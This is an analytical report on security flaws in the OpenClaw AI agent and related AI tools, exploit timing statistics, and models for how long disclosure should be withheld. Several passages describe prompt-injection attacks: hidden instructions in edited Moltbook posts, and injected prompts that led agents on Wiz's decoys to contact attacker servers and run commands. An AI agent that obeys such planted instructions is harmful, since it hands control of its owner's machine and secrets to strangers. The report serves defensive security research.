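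Real attacks could also have gone unnoticed, because an intruder with a stolen token looks much like the owner logging in, and few people monitor the agent on their home computer. Attacks through this flaw were easy from 1 February at the latest and may well have happened, but the evidence doesn't establish the date of any attack. The 20 days from the release to the VulnCheck listing measure how long it took to list the flaw, which isn't necessarily the time to exploit. The first attack could have come earlier, or the listing could rest on a mistake.

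### A decoy on the internet

Attacks on badly configured copies are much better documented. In *Caught in the Wild*, Fogel and Cohen (2026) describe a decoy they set up for the company Pillar Security. The decoy imitated OpenClaw's gateway, which accepts connections and passes commands to the rest of the program, and listened on port 18789, the numbered network channel OpenClaw uses by default. The first probes arrived within minutes.

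Some visitors tried prompt injection. Others bypassed the model and sent requests directly to the gateway, asking for old versions of its connection protocol, which had weaker checks, or trying to run commands. In one sequence, a visitor checked whether the target was a real copy, listed its agents and conversations, and then asked for its configuration, where a real copy would have kept passwords and access keys in plain text.

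Fogel and Cohen concluded that the attackers had read the agent's source code, because the requests matched functions in it. Many did, but some of the attempts to run commands used a format that the agent doesn't support, and Fogel and Cohen suspect that these were aimed at a flaw in a different AI tool. They list only seven source addresses, one of which sent 67% of the traffic. Some of the milder probes could have come from researchers counting copies of the agent, since several companies were scanning the internet for it that week, but other requests tried to read saved conversations, which goes well beyond counting.

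The visitors mainly looked for two weaknesses that the project had fixed in its code on 26 January. Until then, the gateway let anyone in if the owner had set no password. It could also treat strangers as the owner when their connections passed through a reverse proxy, a server that forwards internet traffic to a program behind it. O'Reilly had reported the proxy problem.

Fogel and Cohen published on 29 January and advised owners to update to the latest release. But according to the update feed, the latest version of the Mac app that day was still the 25 January release, which predated both corrections. Mac owners who relied on the standard update could not get the corrected code until the next morning, although attackers could already read it. In the meantime, owners could set a password or disconnect the agent from the internet, which Fogel and Cohen also recommended.

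The decoy could not have recorded attacks through CVE-2026-25253, because those attacks start when an owner opens a malicious page, and a decoy has no owner browsing the web. The Pillar data therefore can't show whether such attacks happened elsewhere.

### How many copies could strangers reach?

Estimates of the number of exposed OpenClaw instances range from about a thousand to more than 300,000. Part of the difference is real growth, but most of it comes from what each scanner counted as an instance.

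OX looked up the agent in Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet. Censys, a similar service, searched for the title of the agent's control page on any port. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (Hunt.io, 2026) used the same idea. Cruz's team at the security-rating firm Bitsight probed the agent's default port across the whole internet every day and added up the distinct copies. SecurityScorecard, another rating firm, combined page icons, certificates and domain names, according to third-party notes titled *SecurityScorecard STRIKE report*. *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) reported SecurityScorecard's highest total. Cheek also used Shodan, but counted every machine with port 18789 open. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) returned to Censys data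 at the end of March.

| Date | Source | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late January | OX Security | Servers found through Shodan | 1,238 |
| 31 January | Censys | Control pages, by title | 21,639 |
| 3 February | *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* | Control pages, by title | about 17,500 |
| 27 January to 8 February | Cruz | Distinct copies on the default port, added up over the period | over 30,000 |
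| 12 February | Constantinescu, citing SecurityScorecard | Copies matched by several technical traces | over 135,000 |
| 18 February | Cheek | Machines with the default port open | over 312,000 |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts | Live copies that Censys recognised on four ports | 63,070 |

The smallest and the largest totals both come from Shodan. An open port doesn't show which program is using it, so the 312,000 machines can't all be counted as running OpenClaw. Cheek's article also gives a total of over 30,000 exposed instances.

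The totals in the middle are too low in some ways and too high in others. Hunt.io found only 47% of the copies it counted on the default port, so Bitsight's probe of that port missed many. But Bitsight's sum includes copies that were online for only a day. Censys searched for pages titled "Moltbot Control" and "clawdbot Control" and left out the newest name, which probably made little difference one day after the release. The two counts by page title suggest that strangers could reach roughly 20,000 copies at any one time around the start of February.

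SecurityScorecard's count of 135,000 is harder to interpret. Constantinescu notes a sharp jump from counts reported the same day, and SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* points readers to a dashboard that updates every 15 minutes. The scanner was probably still working through machines that were already online, or had begun to detect more of them, since tens of thousands of people are unlikely to have put new copies online in a few hours.

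CyberDesserts subtracts the March total from the February one and concludes that exposure fell by about 53%, but the two totals come from different companies with different methods. Censys's own counts tripled between 31 January and 31 March, although the searches on those two dates also differed. Exposure may have peaked in February and then fallen, but these totals aren't enough to establish that.

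Censys found that most of the exposed copies it could see still required a token before a visitor could do anything. This gives some protection, though Cruz found that the agent accepted the single letter "a" as a token.

The page titles also give a rough measure of how many owners had installed the fix for CVE-2026-25253, because the release that contained it was the first under the name OpenClaw. On 3 February, four days after the release, only 8.8% of the copies that Hunt.io found had the new name in their title. In SecurityScorecard's February scans, 22% did. The other 78% still had an old name, so they were almost certainly running a version with the flaw. Some of the increase must come from new owners, not updates. Cruz also saw the number of Moltbot copies rise even after the change to OpenClaw, so old versions were still spreading.

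Hunt.io counted 17,500 exposed copies and called them all vulnerable to CVE-2026-25253, including those with the new name. It also described the flaw as an unprotected page from which anyone could download stored keys, which doesn't match the official record or either finder's account. The number of exposed copies is a poor measure of how many people were at risk from this flaw. The flaw threatened everyone who had logged in to the control page on an old version, and depthfirst notes that most people ran the agent on their own machine, where no scanner could see it.

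### Moltbook's open database

Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and reply to each other, opened on 27 January and went viral together with OpenClaw. It was a separate service with its own founder, who said AI had written all of its code. In *Hacking Moltbook*, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz describe finding within minutes that anyone could read and change Moltbook's whole database.

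The database held 1.5 million access tokens for agents, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents, some of which contained keys for OpenAI's services. A stranger could take over any agent's account or edit existing posts. Edited posts are a greater danger on this network than on an ordinary one, because thousands of agents read them and might follow instructions hidden in them.

Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook made its first fix at 23:29. Wiz then found that outsiders could still change posts, which Moltbook fixed 13 minutes later. Moltbook secured the last exposed tables at 01:00 on 1 February, just under three hours after the report. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reported that O'Reilly had also found the open database, so this was another rediscovery within days.

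Moltbook's founder was no better prepared than Steinberger, but Moltbook runs on its team's own servers, so the fix reached every user at once. Wiz could then publish everything it knew about the flaw without helping anyone exploit it. The fix could not undo any earlier copying, and anyone who had taken a token before 31 January could have kept using it until Moltbook replaced it.

### Which attacks depended on a secret?

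Many of the attacks on OpenClaw in these weeks required no secret information, so a longer disclosure window would not have prevented them. Anyone who finds the address of an agent put on the internet without a password can attack it. Attackers can also guess weak passwords, and the malicious skills that Cheek describes relied on persuading owners to install them.

The proxy problem falls somewhere in between. It affected only people who had connected the agent to the internet in a particular way, but it was also a real mistake in the code that was found, reported and fixed. Visitors to the decoy tried to exploit it in the days between the release of the corrected code and the release of the corrected Mac app. Releasing the two together would have eliminated that gap, and that would have mattered more than when anyone published a full account.

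CVE-2026-25253 is the clearest case in which a disclosure window could have made a difference. Under Project Zero's old 90+30 rule, the details would have stayed private until 1 March, 30 days after the release. A plain 90-day window starting with Ethiack's report would have lasted until 26 April. Instead, owners had two or three days to update between the release and depthfirst's explanation, or possibly none if the post on X revealed the method. Withholding the details for a month would have kept easy instructions from unskilled attackers while more people updated. It would have hindered skilled attackers less, because they could read the fix in the public code from 28 January.

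Silence also had a disadvantage for people who had not yet installed the agent. Bitsight's daily count of exposed copies rose by 177% between 27 and 28 January, while Ethiack and the maintainers were working on the fix. The new owners almost certainly installed a version with the flaw. Secrecy gave them some protection from copycats during those days, but without disclosure they could not have known that it would be safer to wait until Friday, 30 January, to install it.

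## How soon after disclosure are flaws attacked?

Attackers use only one or two in every hundred published flaws. The first known attack on one of these can come within hours of publication or several years later. In roughly a quarter of cases or more, it comes on or before the day of publication. Analysts disagree about whether attackers are getting faster. By one industry average, the first attack now comes a week before the fix, while a survey from November 2026 found no clear change since 2022. The analysts disagree mostly because they counted different flaws and compared different dates.

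### Five measurements

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, tracks the mean time from the release of a fix to the first attack it knows of. This mean fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023, according to *SoK*, a survey of what language models can do in vulnerability research (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026). Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* estimated the mean for 2025 at minus seven days, so on average the first attack came a week before the fix.

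Rapid7 (2026), another security company, measured the time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on CISA's known-exploited list. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5 days in 2025. Rapid7 also counted 146 newly published flaws with a severity of at least 7 out of 10 that attackers used that year, up from 71 the year before.

VulnCheck keeps a longer list of attacked flaws than CISA, and in 2025 it added 884 to CISA's 245. For each new entry, VulnCheck compares the publication date of the CVE record with the earliest evidence of an attack. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) found such evidence on or before the publication date for about 29% of the 2025 entries. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found it for only 23.4% of the 495 entries added in the first half of 2026. By that measure attackers had slowed slightly, but the median time from publication to the first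 evidence of an attack fell from 120 days to 80.

The Zero Day Clock, a public website, shows the steepest decline in the time from disclosure to first known exploit. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) reproduces the site's data and examines their weaknesses. The site matches 3,549 flaws with the date of the first known exploit, using ten sources, including CISA's list and collections of public exploit code. The median time was 771 days for flaws disclosed in 2018, 68 days for 2021, about five for 2023 and zero for 2025.

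Lbath and colleagues used CISA's list and reached a different result. Among flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of the CVE record, the median time to listing was between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026, and CISA listed 24% to 30% on or before the day of the record. Neither figure showed a trend. Public exploit code appeared a median of five days after the record in 2026, compared with one or two days from 2020 to 2025.

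| Source | Flaws counted | From | To | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Flaws with an observed attack | Release of the fix | First observed attack | Mean of 63 days (2018–19), 5 (2023), −7 (2025) |
| Rapid7 | Flaws on CISA's list | Publication | Listing by CISA | Median down from 8.5 days to 5 |
| VulnCheck | Flaws newly known to be exploited | CVE publication | Earliest evidence of an attack | Median down from 120 days to 80; share on or before publication down from 29% to 23.4% |
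| Zero Day Clock | Flaws with a known exploit | Disclosure | First exploit, including public code | Median of 771 days (2018), 0 (2025) |
| Lbath and colleagues | Flaws that CISA listed within 90 days | CVE record | Listing by CISA | Median of 2 to 5 days every year since 2022 |

### How identical attacks can look faster

A decline can appear even if attackers have not changed, as an invented example shows. Suppose software makers publish 500 flaws on 1 January 2022 and another 500 on 1 January 2025. Attackers eventually use seven flaws from each group, or 1.4%. In both groups, the first attack on each of the seven comes, respectively, 60 days before publication, on the day of publication, and 2, 5, 40, 400 and 900 days afterwards.

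An analyst looking back at the end of 2025 can count all seven attacks on the older group but only five of the seven on the newer group, because the two slowest have not happened yet.

| | Flaws from 2022 | Flaws from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws attacked so far | 7 of 500 | 5 of 500 |
| Median delay | 5 days | 2 days |
| Mean delay | 184 days | −3 days |
| Median delay, attacks within 90 days only | 2 days | 2 days |
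| Share of all 500 flaws attacked within 90 days | 1% | 1% |

The analyst could truthfully report that the mean had fallen from six months to below zero. But the difference disappears in the last two rows, where each flaw has had the same 90 days in which it could be attacked. Mosk (2026) takes the same approach in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, following every flaw for a fixed number of days after publication and leaving out those too recent to have completed the period.

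One extreme case can also move the mean a long way. If investigators found that the earliest attack on the 2025 group had begun 300 days before publication instead of 60, the mean would drop to minus 51 days, while the median would stay at 2. Attacks do start that early, as the 312-day average in Bilge and Dumitraş's study shows. A few such attacks could pull Mandiant's mean below zero even if most attacks came after the fix, so minus seven days doesn't describe a typical flaw.

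All five measurements also leave out the flaws that nobody attacked. In the example, the median of two days covers only the attacked flaws, and by then attackers have used three of all 500 flaws. Mosk tracked about 100,000 real flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026. By late October 2026, attackers had used between 1.4% and 2.4% of them, depending on the group of makers.

In the largest group in Mosk's data, which includes most small software makers, about 15 of every 1,000 published flaws had a known attack. Attackers were already exploiting six of those flaws when the record came out, and began exploiting four more within 90 days and the other five later. The rest had no known attack, though some of them will probably get one.

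VulnCheck also gives a figure of 1.4% for a different measure, the number of flaws newly known to be exploited in the first half of 2026 divided by the number of CVE records published in those six months. Many of the exploited flaws were years old, so this ratio is not the share of flaws that attackers ever use. It was 2.7% in late 2023 and has fallen mainly because the number of CVE records has grown quickly.

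### How much of the speed-up is real?

The Zero Day Clock groups flaws by year of disclosure, so it has the problem in the example. When Mayoral-Vilches took the data in July 2026, exploits had had about eight years to appear for a flaw disclosed in 2018, but only about one year for a flaw disclosed in 2025. He points out a different problem, which is that the site records most dates to the nearest day, so an exploit that appears ten hours after disclosure can count as zero days. He still considers the direction and rough size of the decline robust. That may be right for the earlier years, but comparing 2018 with 2025 must exaggerate the decline, and nobody has calculated by how much.

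Trends measured from CISA's list depend heavily on which flaws are counted. Mayoral-Vilches repeated the analysis with the European Union's vulnerability database, expecting an independent check, but 99.8% of the exploited flaws in it were also on CISA's list. The median time to listing fell from 202 days for flaws published in 2021 to 24 for 2022 and five for 2023. CISA began the list in November 2021, so it could add many older flaws only long after their publication. Lbath and colleagues started from almost the same entries, kept only those from the first 90 days after publication, and found no decline since 2022. Rapid7's figure also comes from this list, and its drop of 3.5 days is about the size of the differences between years in which Lbath and colleagues found no trend.

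Because of the 90-day limit, a stable median among quick attacks doesn't rule out a change among slower ones. If attackers started exploiting some flaws after 60 days instead of a year, those flaws would enter the sample for the first time. They would be among its slowest cases, so they could raise the median even though attacks had sped up.

Counting attacks within a fixed period avoids this problem. VulnCheck reports that attackers used roughly 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 within 31 days of publication, close to its figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. Far more flaws were published in 2026, so any given flaw was less likely to be attacked early.

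VulnCheck's median fell by 40 days, even though the share attacked by publication day also fell, because old flaws made up a smaller share of the list. In the same counts, flaws that were more than a year old when the first evidence of attack appeared made up 36% of the entries in 2025 and 30% in 2026. Quick attacks were about as common in both years, with 38.0% of the 2025 entries and 38.6% of the 2026 entries attacked by day 31. The flood of new CVE records may have reduced the share of old flaws by giving attackers many more young ones to choose from.

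There is reasonably good evidence that attackers became much faster before 2023, but only weak evidence that they have done so since. Even if they haven't, they have long been fast enough to attack anyone who takes a month to update before the update is installed.

### Which dates to compare

The reported time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation can vary by weeks, depending on which event is used as the end point. In April 2026 the maintainers of Marimo, a program for writing and running Python code in a browser, disclosed a flaw that let strangers run commands on the machine without logging in. The advisory came out on 8 April, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Marimo Flaw Exploited Hours After Public Disclosure*. The cloud security company Sysdig saw the first attempt 9 hours and 41 minutes later, according to eSecurity Planet's *Marimo RCE Flaw Exploited Within Hours of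 Disclosure*. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited flaws on 23 April (GCVE, 2026). The time to exploit is under ten hours if measured to the first attempt, and 15 days if measured to the listing.

The starting date can also mislead, because the CVE record often comes out after the fix, as it did for OpenClaw's CVE-2026-25253. In VulnCheck's statistics, an attack on that flaw on 31 January would have counted as coming before publication, even though the fixed version was already available. VulnCheck warns that a flaw exploited on the day its CVE record comes out isn't necessarily a zero-day, meaning a flaw that attackers use before a fix exists. VulnCheck itself published the CVE records for 81 of its 884 entries in 2025. If a company publishes a record because it saw an attack on an unlisted flaw, the attack will always come before the record.

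The Zero Day Clock also counts a researcher's published demonstration as an exploit, even if nobody has used it in an attack. In Mosk's largest group, 4.75% of flaws had public exploit code and only 1.5% had a known attack. A measure that stops when exploit code is first published therefore includes many flaws that attackers may never have used.

The measured delay also depends on when someone notices the attack. For exploited flaws in products of the large US companies that Mosk studied, the median time from publication to the first evidence of an attack was zero days. For Chinese companies it was 175 days. Most of the exploited Chinese flaws were in devices such as routers and cameras, and Mosk attributes the gap to later detection rather than to attackers finding the products less attractive. An AI agent on a home computer is probably more like a neglected router than a server that a security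 team watches, so late evidence of an attack on it would be a poor guide to when the attacks began.

### How long makers take to fix a flaw

Lbath and colleagues also examined whether makers had become faster or slower at producing fixes. They sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which publishes the dates of each report and release. The median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the most recent quarter was 148 days, but the data for that quarter cover only six weeks and 28 fixed flaws.

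Google fixes flaws in its Chrome browser faster. The median for reports from outsiders was 50 days from 2020 to 2023 and between 36 and 45 days in 2026. Reports that credited an AI system took 16 to 26 days. Lbath and colleagues don't establish why. AI systems may write clearer reports or find flaws that are easier to repair.

These medians include only flaws that makers fixed. When finders sent large batches of reports to outside maintainers, the maintainers fixed between 5% and 26% of the reported flaws. A program's median can therefore stay stable while its backlog of reports grows.

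A 100-day time to fix is counted from a private report and a five-day time to attack from a public record, so the difference doesn't mean that makers are 95 days too slow. Under coordinated disclosure, the fix is normally ready before the public record appears. The two periods overlap only if a deadline passes without a fix, the secret leaks, or attackers find the flaw themselves. The public period is much more of a problem for owners than for makers, because owners may still have the old version when it begins.

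### Has AI made attackers faster?

Most of the recorded decline came too early for AI to have caused it. Mandiant's mean and the Zero Day Clock's median had both already fallen to five days by 2023, when language models were not yet finding flaws in real software. Mayoral-Vilches, who argues that AI attackers make European product rules obsolete, also does not attribute the earlier decline to AI.

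AI can shorten the work of developing attacks. Lbath and colleagues describe demonstrations in which Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to selected partners, used public fixes to write exploits for browser engines within hours. GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, developed attacks on six releases of Firefox, using only information that was public when each release came out. Attackers have also used AI agents in real break-ins, but no source has yet attributed a measurable share of intrusions to them.

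AI has had a clearer effect on the number of known flaws. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new records in the CVE list in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Only 2.4% to 2.8% of the 2026 records name an AI system as the finder, but most records name no tool, so the true share found by AI is higher. VulnCheck found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws that AI had helped to find, or 1.3%, which is about the same as its rate for flaws in general.

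Mosk tested the same worry more carefully. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large American companies early access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. Chinese companies could not join, so Mosk used them as a comparison group. The companies with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese companies. The probability that attackers used one of their flaws within a month of disclosure was 1.4% before the launch and fell by about two thirds afterwards.

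The probability fell because the companies had published many additional flaws that nobody attacked. Compared with other large companies outside China, the number of their flaws that attackers used did not change. It stayed at about 6.5 a month across the whole group, counting attacks up to three months after publication. Mosk can exclude a doubling of attacks, but the numbers are too small to exclude a moderate rise or fall.

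Mosk's result concerns what happens when defenders publish more, and the attackers in his data did not have Mythos Preview. According to Lbath and colleagues, GLM 5.3, which developed complete exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests, came out four months after the partners got access to Mythos Preview. The CISA figures for 2026 end with flaws published in mid-July, so they cover little or none of the time in which attackers could have used a model of that strength. Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for the stable figures, but the records don't show which is correct. Defenders may have kept up with the larger number of flaws, or attackers may not yet be using AI widely or in ways that appear in the lists.

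### AI tools attacked within hours

VulnCheck counted 28 flaws in AI products among its new entries in the first half of 2026, compared with 14 in all of 2025. The products include OpenClaw, Ollama and several tools for building agents. Some of the increase may come from better detection, because VulnCheck and others now run vulnerable copies of such tools to see who attacks them. VulnCheck's copies recorded attacks on ten of the 28 flaws.

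The best-documented case of a fast attack involves Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents by drawing diagrams. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) describes a flaw that let anyone run code on an exposed Langflow server with a single request and no password. The advisory appeared at 20:05 UTC on 17 March 2026. Sysdig then set up decoy servers in several regions, and the first attempt against them came at 16:04 the next day, just under 20 hours after the advisory. Sysdig could have missed attempts in the first few hours because the decoys were not yet running.

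Sysdig found no public exploit code at the time, but the advisory included the vulnerable address on the server and how an outsider could insert code, which was enough to build an attack. The first attackers only ran a harmless command and had the result sent to their own server, to confirm that the attack worked. Four internet addresses sent the same code, and Sysdig thinks they probably belonged to one operator. Just under 25 hours after the advisory, a more capable attacker began reading the settings where Langflow normally keeps passwords and access keys. Sysdig's headline figure of 20 hours is the time to the first successful test, and the theft of secrets began about five hours later.

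PraisonAI, a tool for running several agents together, drew attention even faster. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Sysdig's times for CVE-2026-44338, a flaw that let outsiders skip the login. The advisory came out at 13:56 UTC on 11 May, and a request aimed at the vulnerable part of the program arrived 3 hours and 44 minutes later, at 17:40. It came from a scanner that identified itself as "CVE-Detector/1.0" and was looking for vulnerable copies. The scanner could have belonged to a criminal or a researcher, so the request shows that somebody was looking for the flaw but may not have been part of an attack.

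PraisonAI was also a small project, with about 7,100 GitHub stars according to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-44338* (2026). Marimo had about 20,000 and Langflow more than 145,000. A project evidently doesn't have to be famous for somebody to scan for its flaws on the day of the advisory. Scanning takes little effort once a person has written the test, because a program can try it on every address on the internet.

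Attackers also quickly targeted LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to language models from different companies. Expert Insights' *Attackers Exploit Enterprise AI Infrastructure To Launch Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that decoys run by the security company Zenity received hundreds of attempts to exploit a serious flaw in LiteLLM on the day its maintainers fixed it. A gateway of this kind can hold the access keys for every model it connects to, so a single break-in can give an attacker all of them.

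For *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, Wiz ran decoys that imitated LiteLLM, Langflow, Ollama and other AI software for 90 days. In LiteLLM, attackers used a flaw that made the program accept any single character as an access token. They also abused a function for testing connections, which ran any command a visitor entered. Some used it to install a cryptocurrency miner, and sent back a valid reply so that the test appeared to succeed.

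Other attackers on the Wiz decoys used prompt injection, which needed no flaw in the code, to make AI agents contact an internet address that the attackers controlled. A visit to that address showed them that the agent followed strangers' instructions and could run commands, so they sent more harmful commands. Wiz did not capture the wording of these prompts and reconstructed them from the commands the agents ran. Time to exploit does not apply to such attacks because they do not depend on a disclosure.

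Wiz gives no times for the other attacks either, but it reports that attackers of open-source AI software often start work as soon as a fix appears in the public code, before the flaw has a CVE number. If that is common, counting from the advisory leaves out some of the time attackers spent preparing. An attack ten hours after the advisory may follow several days of work, during which owners had no notice that they needed to update.

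### How far the fast cases generalise

Sysdig wrote about Langflow, Marimo and PraisonAI because their flaws were probed so quickly. It would have had less reason to write about a flaw that nobody touched for six months. Sysdig also sells software that detects attacks in progress, so short times help its business. To estimate a typical time, someone would have to monitor the flaws in every advisory for AI tools over a period and count those that attracted no attacks. None of these companies has published such a count.

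The three flaws were also easy to attack quickly, because each let an outsider get past the login or run commands without logging in, on any copy reachable over the internet. For flaws of that kind, the cases are good evidence that maintainers should expect attack attempts on the day of the advisory. They are weaker evidence about real victims, because Sysdig's Langflow times come from decoys, which can't show how many owners lost data.

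Exploiting CVE-2026-25253 required an OpenClaw owner to open a malicious page, so a scanner alone was not enough. The hours-long delays measured for Langflow and PraisonAI are therefore weak evidence of how soon attackers would have used the OpenClaw flaw.

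## How long should a flaw stay secret?

A flaw is worth keeping secret while the agent's maker works on a fix, as long as attackers are unlikely to find it themselves. If they will probably find it within weeks, a 90-day secrecy period gives owners little protection by its end. Once a fix is out, the harm depends mainly on how quickly owners install it. A simple model can estimate the size of these effects, but nobody has measured its most important number for AI agents.

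### A model of the harm

The model is an illustration, not a forecast. It adapts the earlier sum of attackers times unfixed copies, replacing the number of attackers with the chance that they know the flaw:

expected harm ∝ sum over all days t of P(t) × U(t)

P(t) is that chance on day t, and U(t) is again the number of unfixed copies. The result is in copy-days, where one copy-day is one unfixed copy running for one day while attackers know the flaw.

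Before the fix is out, attackers can learn of the flaw only by finding it themselves. If they are equally likely to find it on any day, the chance that they know it by day t is

P(t) = 1 − e^(−rt)

where r is the rate of rediscovery per day. After the release, the model takes the pessimistic view that attackers learn of the flaw from the fix at once, so P(t) is 1. The number of unfixed copies then halves every h days.

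Suppose Porter, the imaginary agent, has 100,000 copies. If the rediscovery rate, r, gives attackers a 10% chance per year of finding the flaw, the risk that they find it during 90 days of secrecy is 2.6%. If r gives them a 50% chance per month, the risk is 50% after 30 days, 75% after 60 and 87.5% after 90.

| Release of the fix | Copy-days before release, at 10% a year | Copy-days before release, at 50% a month |
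|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | about 60 | about 4,550 |
| Day 37 | about 20,000 | about 1.2 million |
| Day 90 | about 116,000 | about 5.2 million |

OpenClaw's maintainers took about two days to fix their code, while servers that supply agents with tools take an average of 37 days to fix.

The harm after release is 100,000 × h / 0.693 copy-days, whatever r is. That is about 2.0 million copy-days for a half-life of 14 days and about 0.29 million for a half-life of two days.

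At the lower rate, owners' delay in installing a fix does far more harm than the period of secrecy before its release. Even 90 days of secrecy does less than half as much harm as the delay in updating when updates have a half-life of two days. At the higher rate, a slow fix can do as much harm as slow updating. The harm before and after release is equal if the fix takes about 50 days and the half-life is 14 days, or if the fix takes about 17 days and the half-life is two days.

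Real owners install updates more slowly than either half-life implies. Lbath and colleagues cite measurements of 8.4 million vulnerable machines, in which silent automatic updates reached half the machines in 27 days and manual updates took 41. In the model, these half-lives result in 3.9 million and 5.9 million copy-days. Shortening the half-life by one day always saves about 144,000 copy-days. Releasing the fix one day earlier saves at most 100,000, and on day 37 it saves about 57,000 at the higher rate and 1,100 at the lower one.

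### If the deadline passes without a fix

If a researcher publishes a flaw that has no fix, every attacker can learn about it while all 100,000 copies are still vulnerable. Each day after that adds 100,000 copy-days. If the researcher were still keeping the flaw secret on day 90, that day would add only 2,600 copy-days at the lower rate of rediscovery, but 87,500 at the higher one.

Publishing a flaw can be worth the extra harm if it makes the maker release a fix sooner. Suppose a maker would release the fix on day 180 if left alone, but on day 100 if the researcher publishes on day 90. At the lower rate, the harm before the release is 0.46 million copy-days with silence and 1.1 million with publication. At the higher rate, it is 13.7 million with silence and 6.2 million with publication. If attackers had only a 10% chance per year of finding the flaw, publication would reduce the harm only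 when the maker would otherwise take more than about 280 days to release the fix.

Owners can also protect themselves by switching the program off. At the higher rate, publishing the flaw on day 90 reduces that day's harm if more than 12.5% of owners switch the program off, but at the lower rate more than 97% would have to. Warning users without publishing the method, as Ranum proposes, could persuade some owners to switch it off while giving attackers less help.

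### Would it be better to say nothing?

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, asked in 2004 whether finders should report flaws at all. A fix always tells attackers something, and many owners install it late, so a report leads to attacks that might otherwise never have happened. Silence does harm only if an attacker finds the same flaw. Rescorla concluded that reporting reduces the harm only if

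p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

Here p is the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, C_pub is the harm from attacks after it becomes public, and C_priv is the harm done earlier by the few attackers who found it in secret. If secret attacks do a quarter as much harm as public ones, p has to exceed 80%.

Rescorla estimated p from a public database of flaws. If researchers were using up a program's supply of flaws, they should find fewer as the program ages, but Rescorla found little sign of this. In the most favourable reading of the data, half of the flaws come to light within 2.5 years, which is about a 24% chance per year or 7% in 90 days. In the least favourable reading, the supply is practically endless and p is close to zero. Rescorla added that people prefer harm later to harm now, so even if attackers eventually found every flaw, the future harm would count for only 89% of the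 same harm today, at a discount rate of 3% a year.

This estimate treats every flaw in a program as equally likely to be found next. In a mailing-list exchange with Rescorla, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that experience showed people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla answered that the question was open and needed more study.

In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment searched Microsoft's security bulletins for flaws that had more than one independent finder. Of the 182 flaws from 2002 to 2004 for which Microsoft credited a finder, at least 14 (7.7%) had two or three. Where both dates were known, the second report came between six days and roughly two years after the first. Ozment thought the count was too low, because Microsoft may not have credited every finder and nobody would report a flaw again after it was fixed.

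Ozment also gave reasons why different people independently find the same flaw. They use similar tools, and the parts of a program that matter for security may be small. When somebody invents a new kind of attack, many people try it on the same popular products. A new product still contains its most obvious flaws. All of these reasons apply to a viral agent in its first weeks.

Ozment's count shows that rediscovery isn't negligible, but it doesn't on its own satisfy Rescorla's inequality. With p at 7.7%, secret attacks would have to do twelve times as much harm as public ones before reporting did more good than harm. The true p is higher, since the count covers only the months Microsoft spent on each fix and not the flaw's whole life. How much higher depends on how fast the supply of flaws runs out. Lbath and colleagues found no sign that it was running out even in 2026, when serious flaws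 at least ten years old were appearing 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025.

When there are many flaws, two finders are unlikely to find the same one, but only if they search at random. If the chance of rediscovery, r, is really 50% a month, an attacker is almost certain to find the flaw within a year. Staying silent then only delays the public attacks and allows secret ones before them, so reporting is better by Rescorla's own inequality.

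### Two estimates from 2017

In 2017, two research groups measured how often secret flaws are rediscovered and reached very different figures. Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied about 200 flaws that a private group had collected for use in attacks. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the chance that somebody else discovered a given flaw was less than 1% within 90 days and 5.7% within a year, though 40% of the flaws became public over the life of the collection.

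Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, checked 2,679 serious flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, an encryption library, for duplicate reports, and found that at least two parties had independently reported 12.7% of them. CyberScoop reported at the time that the first version of the study put the annual rate at 15% to 20%. The researchers lowered the estimate after discovering that Google's testing software had generated many of the Chrome duplicates automatically.

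| Source | Flaws | Found again within 90 days | Found again within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescorla, highest estimate | Flaws in a public database | about 7% | about 24% |
| Ozment | 182 credited flaws in Microsoft products | 7.7%, in the varying time before a fix | not measured |
| RAND, from Lawfare | About 200 flaws held in secret | under 1% | 5.7% |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 1,798 serious flaws | 9.5% | 10.2% |
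| Herr and colleagues, Android | 352 serious flaws | 20.2% | 21.9% |

The two groups studied different kinds of flaw. An attacker who wants to use a flaw for years will choose one that is hard to find, whereas people who report flaws to Google send whatever they have. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes Brown, of the flaw-selling company Exodus, who said such a flaw usually lasts closer to one year than to RAND's average of 6.9 years. Some of these flaws probably stop working because a maker changes the code, so their lifespan doesn't directly show how often flaws are rediscovered.

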